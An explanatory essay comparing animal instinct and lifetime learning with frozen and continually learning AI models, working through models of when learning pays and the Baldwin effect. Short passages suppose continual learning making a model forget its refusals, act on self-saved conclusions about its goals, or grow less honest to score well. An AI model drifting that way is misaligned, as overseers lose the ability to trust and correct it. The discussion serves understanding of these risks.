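# Instinct and Lifetime Learning as Models for Frozen and Continually Learning AI

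## Innate and learned behaviour, and frozen and learning AI

Animals behave partly in ways that evolution fixed in their species and partly in ways they learn during their lives. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems show a similar contrast. Developers often train a model, release it and then leave its learned parameters unchanged, while other systems keep changing through use. Biologists have argued since Darwin about what animals inherit and what they learn, and the comparison raises the question of how much of their work applies to AI.

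Sea turtle hatchlings have a fixed response to light that can lead them away from the sea. They hatch on beaches, mostly at night, and head for the water without having learned the way. *Artificial light on water attracts turtle hatchlings during their near shore transit* (2016) describes this orientation as innate, with light cues drawing the hatchlings towards the horizon over the sea, which is brighter on a natural beach. *Disorientation patterns of loggerhead sea turtle (Caretta caretta) hatchlings in Pinellas County* (McNally, Oakley and colleagues, 2026) describes how artificial lights on built-up shores in Florida hide the contrast between dark dunes and bright sea, so that some hatchlings crawl towards roads, car parks and buildings.

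Freshwater crocodiles in north-western Australia also encountered a new animal, the poisonous cane toad, which people brought to the country in 1935. Most Australian predators have no evolutionary history with such toads and die within minutes of trying to eat one. *Taste aversion training can educate free-ranging crocodiles against toxic invaders* (Ward-Fear, Bruny and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers cut the poisonous parts out of toad carcasses, injected them with a salt that causes nausea, and hung them over the crocodiles' pools. The crocodiles soon avoided the toad baits but kept eating chicken. They learned this within their own lifetimes, but only because the researchers had made the toads safe enough for them to survive eating one.

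One question for AI is whether a model whose parameters no longer change is brittle in the way an instinct is, reliable in the conditions that shaped it but liable to fail outside them. The other is whether a system that keeps learning after release can keep up with a changing world without its values changing in ways nobody intended.

### Innate responses, learning and plasticity

An innate response, or instinct, is behaviour an animal shows without having learned it from experience, because evolution shaped its development to produce it. Lifetime learning is change in an individual's behaviour that its own experience causes and that its genes do not pass on. (Learning can still affect which genes natural selection favours, so that a once-learned behaviour may end up innate; biologists call this the Baldwin effect.)

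Plasticity is the capacity of one genotype, an individual's set of genes, to produce different traits or behaviour in different conditions. Learning is one form of plasticity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009) gives an example of another form, in which the water flea *Daphnia pulex* grows defensive armour if it detects chemical traces of predators as it develops. *Linking appraisal to behavioral flexibility in animals* (2015) points out that behavioural plasticity lets an animal adjust faster than its species' genes can change.

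Plasticity can change over a lifetime. A sensitive period is a stage of life in which experience shapes an individual more strongly than at other stages. Frankenhuis and Walasek (2019), in *Modeling the evolution of sensitive periods*, mention that some bird species can learn new songs only in their first weeks, while others keep the ability for life. In their sense of the term, later experience may still alter what an animal acquired during a sensitive period.

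Scientists have never agreed on one definition of "innate". Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen, the founders of ethology (the biological study of behaviour), relied on deprivation experiments. A researcher might raise a songbird from the egg without letting it hear its own species. If it sang the species' usual song the following spring, they called the song innate. The psychologist Daniel Lehrman objected in 1953, and Tinbergen later agreed, that such an experiment shows only that the bird can do without the particular experience the researcher withheld. It leaves open what other features of its surroundings the song needed in order to develop.

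Lorenz instead revised the idea and asked where the information that fits a behaviour to its surroundings comes from. The water flea gathers its information about predators while it grows. For other traits, natural selection built up the information over generations. Many scientists now regard "innate or acquired" as a false choice, because genes and environment both contribute to every trait. That objection does not apply to the definition of an innate response above, which rules out learning as the source of the behaviour but allows for other environmental influences.

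### Closed and open programs

The biologist Ernst Mayr drew a more useful distinction, between closed and open programs. In *The Idea of Teleology*, Mayr (1992) borrowed the word "program" from computing to mean coded information that guides a process or behaviour towards a goal. DNA holds the complete instructions for a closed program, while an open program leaves room for information the animal takes in during its life. Mayr thought that closed programs control most instinctive behaviour in insects and lower invertebrates, and that open programs control most behaviour in higher animals. However, some solitary wasps rely on individual experience for their nest sites.

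Mayr's example of an open program is a gosling following its parent. The gosling inherits the tendency to follow, but it learns what to follow through imprinting, a rapid form of early learning.

The open part of a program also has some innate structure. *Origins of Knowledge* (Versace and Vallortigara, 2015) reviews experiments on newly hatched chicks, which also imprint. Chicks that have never seen a face prefer to approach face-like patterns. They also prefer the movement of a walking animal to that of the same animal turning rigidly on its axis. Such preferences may steer a chick towards imprinting on a hen rather than on a lifeless object nearby.

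Inheritance also affects which lessons an animal learns easily. In a classic experiment, reported in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, Garcia and Koelling (1966) let thirsty rats lick at a spout and paired the licking with either a sweet taste or a light and a click. They then punished the drinking with either an electric shock to the feet or illness caused by X-rays. Rats that got shocks learned to avoid the "bright, noisy" water but not the sweet water, and rats that fell ill learned the reverse (summarised in Garcia, 1981).

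So the rats could learn about either cue and from either punishment, but the punishment affected which cue they learned to avoid. This bias suits an animal that mostly encounters poison in its food. The crocodiles changed their diet through the same kind of learning, and Ward-Fear and colleagues describe the readiness to learn from nausea as innate.

Enquist, Lind and Ghirlanda (2016), in *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour*, put the division of labour into a small piece of mathematics. Suppose a bird finds a fruit and pecks it. Let *v* be the bird's current estimate of what pecking is worth in that situation, and *u* the reward value of the result, a taste of sweet juice. After each try the estimate changes by

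Δ*v* = α(*u* − *v*),

where α is a learning rate. If *u* is higher than the bird's estimate, the estimate rises, and over many tries *v* settles at *u*. Experience moves *v*. In the model the genes set *u*, so the bird can learn any number of new ways to find sweet things without unlearning its liking for sweetness.

In their full model, a neutral event that regularly comes before a reward can take on value of its own. For example, a dog that hears a click before each meal ends up working for the click. Experience can therefore change what an animal pursues, but its inherited values remain and keep guiding what it learns.

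### Weights, training and release

The AI systems discussed here are mostly large language models, which power chatbots and coding assistants. These models are neural networks, large webs of simple calculations. A network's weights are the numbers that set how strongly each calculation affects the next, and a big model has billions of them.

Training sets the network's weights. A computer runs an example through the network, measures how far the output falls short of what the developer wants, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers usually train a language model first to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. Later rounds reward some kinds of answer over others, which shapes the model's manner, how readily it helps and which requests it refuses.

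A frozen model is one whose weights do not change after release, when the developer opens it to users. The computer reads the weights to answer a question but does not change them, so everyone who uses that version uses the same weights, even a year later. Freezing is the developer's choice, since further training is technically possible at any time.

When a model is frozen, people use the same model the developer tested, which is a large practical advantage. AI researcher Stephanie Chan (2026) notes in *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting* that many techniques for evaluating AI and aligning it (roughly, getting it to act as its developers intend) assume a single static model.

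A frozen model looks much like an animal that has only instincts. How similar they are depends partly on whether training is more like evolution or the learning of a single animal, which researchers dispute. It also depends on which other parts of the system can change.

### Four ways a released system can change

In-context learning, the quickest kind of change, is adaptation to the text or events in a model's current input, and it does not alter the weights. A programmer can paste in the manual for an unfamiliar tool, and the model will write code that follows it. The model loses this adaptation once the manual is no longer in its input, whereas a gosling keeps what it has learned about its parent from one day to the next. Even so, a frozen model is not a closed program in Mayr's terms, because training fixed how it responds to new information, but the session provides that information.

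Persistent memory supplies some of that permanence. It consists of notes or records that an AI system stores outside its weights and carries from one session to the next. For example, coding assistants can keep text files of lessons about a project and load them when work resumes. The model then adapts to its notes as it does to anything else in its input. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026) points out that, until recently, any conclusion a model reached about its own goals was lost when the chat ended, whereas a system with memory can save the conclusion and act on it later. If many copies of a model share one memory, all of them can adopt the conclusion. People can read and delete notes written in plain language, but they would have much more trouble doing this with a memory that stores the network's internal numerical states.

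Weight updates from use change the model itself. A person or an automatic process trains it further on what it encountered after release, including its conversations, its successes and failures at a job, and users' corrections. What it learns is stored in the weights, so people cannot read or delete it as they could a line in a file. Small updates can add up, and unless the developer sets a limit, the model may end up very different from the version that passed the tests.

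The last way is to replace the model with a newly trained version. The developer gathers newer data, trains again, tests the result and releases it in place of the old model, often under much the same name. No single model has learned anything since its release, though users may feel that the product has. Replacement is slower than the other routes, but it lets the developer choose the training data and repeat the tests before anyone depends on the new version.

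The term continual learning covers persistent memory and weight updates from use, because both produce lasting change from experience after release, but usage varies. Subramani and colleagues, in the 2026 series *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, call an AI agent a continual learner if it "undergoes persistent updates during deployment", and they count in-context learning over very long inputs as a weak form. They also list an agent's tools and scaffold (the ordinary software that runs the model and passes it information) among the parts that can change. Keeping in-context learning separate is clearer, since it ends with the input. A system with frozen weights can still be a continual learner through its notes.

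Subramani and colleagues also describe an effective continual learner as one that updates constantly, learns useful things efficiently, and keeps the abilities it already had. Networks have particular trouble with the last of these. The loss of earlier abilities or dispositions when a network is trained on new data is called catastrophic forgetting.

### What can go out of date, and what counts as drift

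Mismatch occurs when a disposition suited to the conditions that shaped it fails or does harm in present conditions, as with the turtles. Three things in an AI system can become mismatched in this way.

Knowledge is the most obvious thing a frozen model cannot update. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* imagines a coding model, "CodeBot", that finished training in January and has no information about software libraries released in March. A frozen model also cannot improve its skill, which is how well it does things. CodeBot cannot pick up a team's way of writing code, and it repeats a mistake even after a hundred corrections. The boundary between knowledge and skill is not sharp, but the remedies can differ. Pasting in a page of documentation may supply missing knowledge. For some kinds of skill, Subramani and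 colleagues think weight updates will probably be necessary, because language models have trouble with a lot of new, interrelated material in their input.

A system's values, here meaning what it favours, refuses or pursues, can also go out of date. Suppose a developer trains a model to decline questions about a certain medicine, and a regulator later approves the medicine for sale without a prescription. The model may still decline, even if its input includes a notice of the approval.

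An update aimed at one of the three can disturb another. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative makes this point about safety training, which leads a model to refuse harmful requests. Continual learning would alter the same weights that safety training shaped, so a network that can forget an old ability could also forget to refuse. The bird in Enquist and colleagues' model has some protection against this, because experience can change its estimates but not its inherited reward values. An ordinary neural network has no such separation, but Chan's *CoLLAS 2025 keynote* (2025) raises the possibility of adding a module of core beliefs that stays unchanged while the rest of the model learns.

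Value drift is a lasting change, not intended by the developer, in what an AI system favours, refuses or pursues. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* observes that people whose pay depends on billable hours can become less honest about how they spend their time. An AI system that learns from doing a job might likewise develop whatever traits help it score well at that job.

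Whether a change in a system's values counts as drift depends on the standard used. One possible standard is the version the developer tested before release, which anyone with a copy can compare with the current system. By that standard, every lasting change of values is drift, including changes people would welcome. Another standard is the developer's stated intentions, which may leave room for change. In its constitution for its Claude models, a document describing the character it hopes they will have, Anthropic invites Claude to reflect on its values and asks to hear of any disagreement. If a system unified its scattered moral judgements under a simpler principle and began to give weight to animal suffering, many people would call that progress. But the same sort of reasoning could also lead a system to conclusions that nearly everyone would find atrocious.

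So anyone who claims drift has to say what the values have moved away from, and argue separately that the move was bad. Chan's keynote leaves open how flexible a model's values should be, and treats this as a question for ethics and society as well as engineering. A model with frozen weights and no persistent memory cannot drift by any of these measures, because nothing lasting in it changes. Mismatch can still arise if people change their minds after its release and the model ends up far from what they now want of it.

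## Mathematical models of when learning beats a fixed response

Change in an environment can select both for learning and against it, which Dunlap and Stephens (2016) call a logical paradox in *Reliability, uncertainty, and costs in the evolution of animal learning*. Learning can help an animal adjust to change, but change can also make learning useless. If a berry is safe one week and poisonous the next, a bird gains nothing by remembering last week's meals.

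Their solution builds on a model Stephens published in 1991 and splits change into two quantities. One is how constant the best action is from generation to generation, and the other is how reliably an individual's experience predicts what it should do next. Learning does best when the best action differs between generations but stays the same long enough within a life for an animal to use what it has learned.

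### Constancy and reliability

A simple version of the argument needs one line of algebra. Let a right action be worth 1 and a wrong action 0. A fixed response is right with probability *f*. A learner is right with probability *r*, and learning costs it *c*, in the same units. Learning pays when

*r* − *c* > *f*.

A hypothetical bird can eat two kinds of seed, only one of which is nourishing in any given year. A bird that learns finds the right seed 80% of the time, and subtracting 0.05 for the burden of learning gives it a score of 0.75. If red seeds are nourishing in 60% of years, a bird with an innate preference for red scores 0.60, so the learner does better. If red seeds are nourishing in 90% of years, the innate preference scores 0.90 and the learner does worse, even though its experience is as reliable as before.

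Change between generations lowers *f*, and change within a life lowers *r*, so change can favor either learning or a fixed response. Suppose each seed is the good one half the time in the long run, so that any innate preference scores 0.50, and the learner eats whichever seed was good the day before. If the good seed switches on 5% of days, the learner is right 95% of the time. If it switches on half of all days, the learner is right only half the time, and even a tiny penalty for learning makes it do worse than the innate preference.

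Noise also lowers *r*. If the good seed switches on 5% of days and the bird misjudges which seed was good 20% of the time, its success rate falls from 95% to 77%. *Risk-sensitive learning is a winning strategy for leading an urban invasion*, a study of grackles, separates these two influences in its evolutionary model. One number sets how often the rewarded behaviour changes, and another sets how often the right behaviour brings no food because of that day's particular conditions. Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019), in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, point out that the meaning of "change" varies markedly between models, so two models can seem to conflict about change when they are varying different things.

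McLinn and Stephens (2006), in *What makes information valuable*, made a similar comparison for signals. An animal can always choose the option that is most often correct, or it can follow a signal. Their model predicts that it should follow the signal when the signal is correct more often than that option is. They tested this on captive blue jays. Each jay chose between two stimuli, one of which led to food, while a third stimulus signalled the correct choice. The researchers varied how reliable this signal was. The jays behaved roughly as the model predicts, but they leaned towards the option that was more often correct and sometimes ignored a signal that would have helped them.

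In a later experiment, McLinn and Stephens (2010) let jays decide whether to see the signal and varied the cost of seeing it (*An experimental analysis of receiver economics*). A change in the cost, the reliability or the uncertainty alone could stop the jays from using the signal. This is expected from the inequality, since a large enough change in any one of its terms can reverse it. The experiment tested how jays respond to signals, which is a narrower question than whether learning should evolve. *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009) addressed the broader question and found that constancy and reliability jointly determined whether learning evolved in fruit flies.

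### Costs and unequal mistakes

The term *c* covers several costs. An animal needs a nervous system that can learn and enough food to sustain it, and it takes risks while it tries things out. For the Australian crocodiles, a single unassisted lesson about cane toads could be fatal, leaving no chance to benefit from it. Learning also has an opportunity cost, because an inexperienced learner performs badly at first, when an animal with a good instinct would already be feeding. Dunlap and Stephens argue that predictions about when learning evolves should include this cost.

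The value of information also depends on what the animal can do with it. *Quantifying the Adaptive Value of Learning in Foraging Behavior* (Eliassen, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2009) compares foragers that learn with foragers whose genes fix when they leave a patch of food.

The inequality gives every mistake the same weight, which is often unrealistic. *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition* (Turner, Morgan and Griffiths, 2024) models a jellyfish that can either always swim away or use touch to detect predators. The model contains no learning, but it covers a closely related choice between a fixed response and one that depends on evidence. Using the evidence is better when the energy saved by staying put when it is safe exceeds the losses from missed predators plus the resources the sense organ requires.

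Suppose a predator is present 10% of the time, and the jellyfish loses 1 unit of payoff when it flees needlessly and 20 when it fails to flee from a predator. Its sense of touch is wrong 10% of the time, whether or not a predator is present. Compared with always fleeing, relying on touch saves an average of 1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 units by avoiding needless flight, but loses 20 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.20 to missed predators. The sense is worth having if the sense organ itself reduces the payoff by less than 0.61. If the jellyfish instead loses 100 units when it fails to flee, the average loss to missed predators rises to 1.00. It then does better to flee all the time, even if having the sense organ doesn't reduce the payoff at all.

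In this second case, the blanket response is still the better strategy, even though it suits the situation only 10% of the time and the sense organ is right 90% of the time. An animal can also compromise by fleeing from fainter cues, which causes more false alarms but fewer missed predators. Turner and colleagues use such biases to explain why animals with sophisticated senses sometimes ignore reliable information. By the same reasoning, a developer might want an AI model to refuse a few very dangerous kinds of request whatever its experience suggests, even if it also refuses some harmless ones.

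### Too many situations to inherit

Many earlier models treated change between generations as necessary for learning to evolve. *Environmental complexity favors the evolution of learning* (Dridi and Lehmann, 2015) shows that learning can evolve without it if an individual meets more kinds of challenge than it can inherit responses to. In the paper's model, each individual has a memory with a limited number of slots, each of which stores a response to one challenge, such as a certain predator or food. Evolution sets how many slots hold innate responses. The individual fills the rest by learning, and forgets a learned response if it does not meet that challenge again soon enough.

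The average payoff is

*I* × *C* + (1 − *I*) × [*L* × *K* + (1 − *L*) × *U*].

Here *I* is the chance that the individual has an innate response to the challenge it faces, and *C* is the payoff from a correct response. If it has no innate response, *L* is the chance that its learned memory holds one, which yields a payoff of *K*. Otherwise it guesses, with an average payoff of *U*. More innate slots raise *I* but leave less room for learning, which lowers *L*.

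Suppose an individual has ten slots, each of which can hold an innate response or be used for learning. A correct innate response scores 1, a learned one 0.9 and a guess 0.5. The individual meets only five kinds of challenge for a long stretch, then another five, and so on. If the world contains ten kinds in all, instinct does better. Ten innate responses cover every challenge and score 1, while an individual that uses all ten slots for learning remembers the current challenge about 89% of the time and scores about 0.86.

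If the world contains 100 kinds of challenge, ten innate responses cover only a tenth of them, so the purely innate individual scores 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. The learner still scores about 0.86, because it needs to remember only the five kinds it is currently facing. Every generation faces the same 100 challenges, so the learner's advantage does not depend on change between generations.

Dridi and Lehmann's assumptions put learning at a disadvantage, since innate responses in their model are always correct and learners have no long-term memory. Learning still needs some predictability, because a learner would rarely meet anything it remembered if the set of challenges changed at every step. Their argument gives a reason for AI systems to learn while in use even if the world never changed, because no developer can anticipate every team's way of writing code or every office's filing system.

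### How long a lesson can pay

Learning is more useful when an individual has longer to apply what it learns. *Learning Not to Learn* (Lange and Sprekeler, 2020) analyzes this with a two-armed bandit, an imaginary slot machine with two levers, called arms. A life consists of *T* pulls. The safe arm always pays 0, while the uncertain arm's payout varies around a mean *μ*. For each life, *μ* is drawn once from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation *s*. The uncertain arm is therefore worse on average, but if *s* is large it is better in many lives.

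An individual with a suitable instinct always pulls the safe arm and scores 0. A learner first pulls the uncertain arm *n* times. It then estimates that arm's mean and spends the rest of its life on whichever arm looks better. Its expected total is

−*n* + E[(*T* − *n*) × *μ* × P(*m* > 0)],

where *m* is the learner's estimate of *μ*. The best number of exploratory pulls is the *n* that makes this total largest.

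The term −*n* is the expected loss from exploring, since the uncertain arm yields −1 per pull on average. *T* − *n* is the number of pulls left afterwards. P(*m* > 0) is the chance that exploration leaves the learner with a positive estimate, so that it stays with the uncertain arm and earns *μ* on each remaining pull. If the estimate is negative, the learner returns to the safe arm and earns 0. E is the average over all possible values of *μ*. The total includes the losses of a learner that stays with the uncertain arm after a few lucky pulls even though *μ* is negative.

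The estimate combines an inherited expectation with experience. If *x* is the average payoff from the *n* exploratory pulls and *σ* is the standard deviation of a single payoff around *μ*, then

*m* = (−1/*s*² + *nx*/*σ*²) / (1/*s*² + *n*/*σ*²).

The learner starts with an estimate of −1, the average over all lives. The noisier the payoffs, the less experience changes this estimate. For example, suppose *s* is 2 and a single pull pays 3. If *σ* is 2, the estimate rises from −1 to 1 and the learner stays with the uncertain arm. If *σ* is 6, the same payoff raises the estimate only to −0.6, and the learner goes back to the safe arm.

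In the best case for learning, a single pull reveals the uncertain arm's mean, *μ*, exactly. At *s* = 2, the uncertain arm is better in 31% of lives. Knowing *μ* adds about 0.40 per remaining pull, averaged over all lives, including those in which the safe arm is better and the knowledge adds nothing. Over 100 pulls, the learner loses 1 on average by exploring and gains about 39 from what it learns.

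At *s* = 0.5, the uncertain arm is better in only 2.3% of lives, and usually not by much, so knowing its mean adds only about 0.004 per pull. Over 100 pulls, the gain is roughly 0.42, which is less than the learner loses on its single exploratory pull. The gain equals that loss in a life of about 237 pulls and reaches about 4.2 over 1,000 pulls.

Real pulls are noisy, so even a life of 1,000 pulls may be too short for learning to beat a fixed response. If *σ* is 1, a learner at *s* = 0.5 needs about a dozen exploratory pulls to learn anything useful, and a life of nearly 8,000 pulls to make up the reward it loses by exploring.

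Noise can make an instinct the best strategy even when the right action varies a great deal. When *s* = 2, the uncertain arm is better in 31% of lives, but if *σ* is 20, any exploration in a life of 100 pulls loses more than it gains on average. Twenty-five exploratory pulls lose 25 on average and gain less than 5 in later pulls. In a life of 1,000 pulls, 50 exploratory pulls lose 50 on average and gain about 117.

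Lange and Sprekeler distinguish two reasons for hard-coding a behaviour. The familiar one is that the behaviour suits nearly every individual of a species, so there is little to learn. The other is that the behaviour would be well worth adapting, but learning it takes too long for the individual to benefit. A turtle hatchling, for example, has little chance to practise finding the sea.

In the noisy 100-pull life, the instinct picks the worse arm in nearly a third of lives, yet no learner does better on average. An instinct that seems brittle because it often fails can still be the best strategy available, so failures alone do not show that learning would have helped.

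A system meant to run for a long time has more to gain from learning, because it can explore once and use the result many times. But the relevant lifetime is how long the system can use what it learned, which may be shorter than the product's years of service. A frozen model without persistent memory can use a lesson only for the rest of the session. Persistent memory and weight updates from use extend that time, and if many copies share a lesson, each of them can use it.

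The bandit model also keeps *μ* fixed during a life. In a changing world, a lesson is useful only while it remains true. Lange and Sprekeler suspect that how long conditions stay similar would then matter in much the same way as lifetime does in their model. A system could therefore run for ten years and still have little reason to learn something that changes every week.

### Networks that learn not to learn

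Lange and Sprekeler also tested whether neural networks would arrive at these strategies through training. They used recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next in their internal activity. Training adjusted the weights over 30,000 simulated lives, but the weights stayed fixed within each life. At each pull, the network received its previous action, the resulting payoff and the time. It could store what it learned during a life only in its internal activity, somewhat as a frozen language model learns in context.

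The researchers trained networks for many combinations of *s* and *σ*. To measure exploration, they counted how often each network pulled the uncertain arm on bandits whose safe arm was always better. As the mathematics predicts, some networks explored and then settled on an arm, while others always pulled the safe arm, even in lives where the uncertain one was better. The boundary between the two groups was sharp, and, as predicted, longer lives made learning worthwhile in noisier conditions.

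At the boundary, learning and not learning yield about the same reward, while some strategies between them yield less. Training improves a network in small steps, so it can settle on either strategy and then have difficulty reaching the other. To test this, Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks from different starting points, with settings close to the boundary but on the side where learning is best. Some networks never pulled the uncertain arm, while the rest explored by widely varying amounts. Further from the boundary, all 1,000 networks adopted similar strategies.

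The same training procedure can therefore produce a network that learns on one run and a network with a fixed response on the next. Lange and Sprekeler caution against drawing conclusions from averages over many trained networks, since an average may not describe any of them.

Similar behaviour appeared in a harder task, a maze on a six-by-six grid with three rewards. The smallest reward was always in the same place. The medium one could be in any of five places and the largest in any of 11, and both changed position between lives. After each reward the agent returned to the start, so it could reuse any route it had found. Agents trained for short lives walked to the small reward repeatedly. Those trained for longer lives searched for the medium reward, and those with the longest lives searched for the large one. When too little time remained to reach a distant reward, agents that explored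 switched to the small one nearby.

The researchers then gave agents more or less time than they had trained for. The greater the difference, the less reward the agents got per step. Agents trained for short lifetimes kept using strategies suited to them, even when they had enough time to benefit from searching for better ones. So a mismatch with training conditions can hurt agents that learn too, because training determines how much they explore and when they stop.

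This could cause trouble for robots that engineers train in simulation and then use in the real world. The engineers want a robot to adapt quickly, before it damages itself, so they might give it only a short time to adapt during training. Lange and Sprekeler point out that this biases training towards robots that explore too little or do not learn at all.

### Learning early and then stopping

An individual can also learn for part of its life and then stop. The bandit learner, for example, explores at the start, when it can still benefit from a discovery many times, and then keeps to its choice. Its later behaviour resembles a habit, meaning a learned response that an individual keeps performing without checking whether it still brings a reward. Similarly, once the maze agents had found the large reward, they took a shorter route to it and repeated that route.

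Even a learner that never stops learning will normally change less as it gains experience. In the bandit, each exploratory pull moves the estimate part of the way towards the latest payoff, as in Enquist and colleagues' equation for the pecking bird, but the learning rate shrinks because the learner has more evidence after each pull. For the *k*th pull, the rate is 1/(*k* + *σ*²/*s*²). If *σ* equals *s*, the first pull moves the estimate halfway to the payoff, the tenth moves it one eleventh of the way, and the hundredth moves it about one hundredth of the way.

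Researchers use models of sensitive periods to study how this decline depends on the information available at each age. In *An evolutionary model of sensitive periods when the reliability of cues varies*, Walasek, Frankenhuis and Panchanathan (2022) let the reliability of cues about the environment change as an individual develops. If cues become less reliable with age, natural selection favours sensitive periods only early in development. In other conditions, when a sensitive period starts and ends depends on the details, so the model does not imply that all learning should happen in infancy.

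A made-up example shows what an individual gains and risks by stopping learning. Suppose a life lasts 100 days and each day of acting correctly earns 1 point. A fixed response is right on 60% of days, whether or not conditions change. A learner does no better for its first ten days, then is right on 90% of days. Each day it keeps learning subtracts 0.05 points. Conditions either stay the same throughout or change after day 50. If they change, the old lesson is right on only 30% of days, and learning a new one takes another ten days.

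| Strategy | Total if nothing changes | Total if conditions change after day 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed response | 60 | 60 |
| Learn for ten days, then stop | 86.5 | 56.5 |
| Keep learning | 82 | 76 |

Stopping early is best in the stable world, because the individual keeps the benefit of its lesson and avoids the burden of further learning. In the changing world, stopping early does slightly worse than the fixed response. A developer who trains an AI model and then freezes it takes a similar risk. The model benefits from extensive learning without the burden of more, but what it learned may go out of date. Replacing it with a newly trained version amounts to a new round of learning, at a time the developer chooses.

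### Rewards that come from outside

Most of these models assume that learners do not affect their environment. *The evolutionary consequences of learning under competition* criticises an earlier analysis of learning in games for reducing a population of interacting animals to a fixed, averaged background. If many foragers learn about the same good patch, the patch stops being good. AI systems that learn from the same markets or users could affect each other similarly, and a lesson might lose its value because many of them had learned it.

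The models also take the learner's goal as given. The bird needs seeds that nourish it, the jellyfish must escape to survive, and the learner cannot alter the bandit's payouts. Learning can change how an individual pursues a reward, but the modeller decides what counts as a reward. The models therefore show when learning is beneficial by a fixed standard, but not whether a learner would keep the same goals.

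That assumption is fairly reasonable for animals over evolutionary time, since survival and reproduction determine which learning mechanisms spread, whatever an individual comes to want. It is much less safe for an AI system, because an update that improves its skills can also disturb its values. One could subtract another term from the learner's side of the inequality for the harm from value drift, but none of these models offers a way to estimate it. If that harm builds up along with the benefits of learning, a longer lifetime might not favour learning.

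## Simulations of learning guiding evolution

In the models above, learning and fixed responses are alternatives. Over many generations, the two can also affect each other through the Baldwin effect, which researchers have simulated on computers since the 1980s. These simulations show how a learned behaviour can become an instinct and why it often stays learned.

### Baldwin's proposal

Biologists wanted to know how a habit could become an instinct. One answer, associated with the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, was that parents pass on traits they acquire during their lives. In *A New Factor in Evolution* (1896), the American psychologist James Mark Baldwin offered an explanation that relied only on natural selection.

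Baldwin imagined creatures that held objects with the thumb and fingers on the same side, until some discovered how to grip with the thumb opposite the fingers. If this grip was so useful that all the young that failed to learn it died, the species would survive through those that learned it in each generation. Some of the young would be born with variations that made the grip easier, and natural selection could accumulate these until the grip became an instinct. The young would inherit only the genes their parents were born with, not what their parents had learned.

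The proposal has two steps. First, learning keeps a population alive when it lacks a suitable instinct, or makes a partial instinct useful when it would be useless by itself. Then, if conditions stay the same for long enough, the behaviour becomes instinctive. Turney's *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect* attributes the second step to the drawbacks of learning, such as the danger of finding out about snakes by trial and error.

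Genetic assimilation, a term from the biologist Conrad Waddington, means that a trait which once appeared only in response to an environmental trigger comes to appear without it, as happened in his fruit flies. It resembles the takeover by genes, but the trait need not be a behaviour, have been learned, or have helped the animal survive.

Biologists have disagreed about Baldwin's idea from the start. In *Review of "A New Factor in Evolution" by James Mark Baldwin*, the psychologist James McKeen Cattell doubted that the factor was new. He argued that if the capacity to adapt is itself inborn, chance variation and natural selection still fully explain the evolutionary change. George Gaylord Simpson, who gave the effect its present name in 1953, was also sceptical of it, as was Ernst Mayr, who expected evolution to favour flexible animals over ones with fixed behaviour.

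Le's *Organic Selection and Social Heredity* argues that Simpson's version put too much weight on learned behaviour becoming genetic. Baldwin also described "social heredity", in which the young learn behaviour from their elders by imitation and teaching. If that works reliably, a useful behaviour can last for generations without becoming innate. Baldwin thought that human instincts had partly broken up to make room for social learning.

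### Hinton and Nowlan's simulation

Baldwin had no way to measure how much learning could help evolution. Hinton and Nowlan (1987) tried to measure this in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, using what was, as far as they knew, the first simulation of the effect. They chose an extreme case in which, without learning, natural selection would have almost no differences in fitness to act on.

Each simulated individual has a neural network with 20 possible connections and one gene for each connection. A gene comes in three variants, or alleles. Allele 1 puts the connection in, allele 0 leaves it out, and allele ? gives it a switch that the individual can set during its life. Only one arrangement of the network is useful. If that arrangement has all 20 connections, a network with 19 is no more useful than a network with none.

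Without learning, a population can find this arrangement only by luck, because selection cannot favour a nearly correct arrangement over any other incorrect one. There are 2²⁰ possible arrangements, or just over a million.

The simulation starts with 1,000 individuals. Each gene has a 25% chance of being 1, a 25% chance of being 0 and a 50% chance of being ?. An individual makes up to 1,000 guesses, setting all its switches at random each time. If a guess produces the right network, the individual keeps those settings and stops guessing. An individual with even one 0 can never produce the right network.

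Fitness here means an individual's relative chance of becoming a parent. An individual that succeeds on guess *g* has a fitness of

1 + 19(1 − *g*/1000).

An organism that never succeeds has a fitness of 1, and one born with all 20 connections in place has a fitness of 20. Each offspring takes the first part of its genes from one parent and the rest from another. It inherits ? alleles from its parents but not the settings they discovered, so it has to start guessing again.

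The chance that a starting genome contains no 0 is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, so only about three of the first 1,000 individuals can succeed. They have an average of about 13 switches each. The fitness rule gives the following values for individuals with no wrong alleles.

| Open switches | Chance of success within 1,000 guesses | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 11% | 2.1 |
| 11 | 39% | 5.0 |
| 9 | 86% | 11.6 |
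| 7 | over 99% | 17.6 |
| 5 | almost certain | 19.4 |
| 3 | almost certain | 19.8 |
| 0 | no guess needed | 20 |

Learning lets selection favour genomes that are partly right, not just those that are completely right, because average fitness rises as a genome gets closer to the solution. An individual with nine switches has more than twice the average fitness of one with 11, although both would fail without learning.

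The fitness slope flattens near the top. With five open switches, each guess has a 1 in 32 chance of being right, so an individual needs about 32 guesses on average. Its fitness is then 1 + 19(1 − 32/1000), or about 19.4. The fully innate genome is only 3% fitter, so selection only weakly favors replacing the last few switches with fixed connections.

*Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) describes a typical run in which the 0 alleles disappear by about generation 20. After that, about 55% of the genes are 1 and 45% are ?, and these proportions seem to persist. An average individual therefore keeps about nine switches. Replacing any of these with a 1 would still raise its fitness considerably, so weak selection pressure on the last few switches cannot fully explain why they remain. Chance also matters because the simulation has no mutation, so once every individual has a ? at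 some position, a 1 can never return there.

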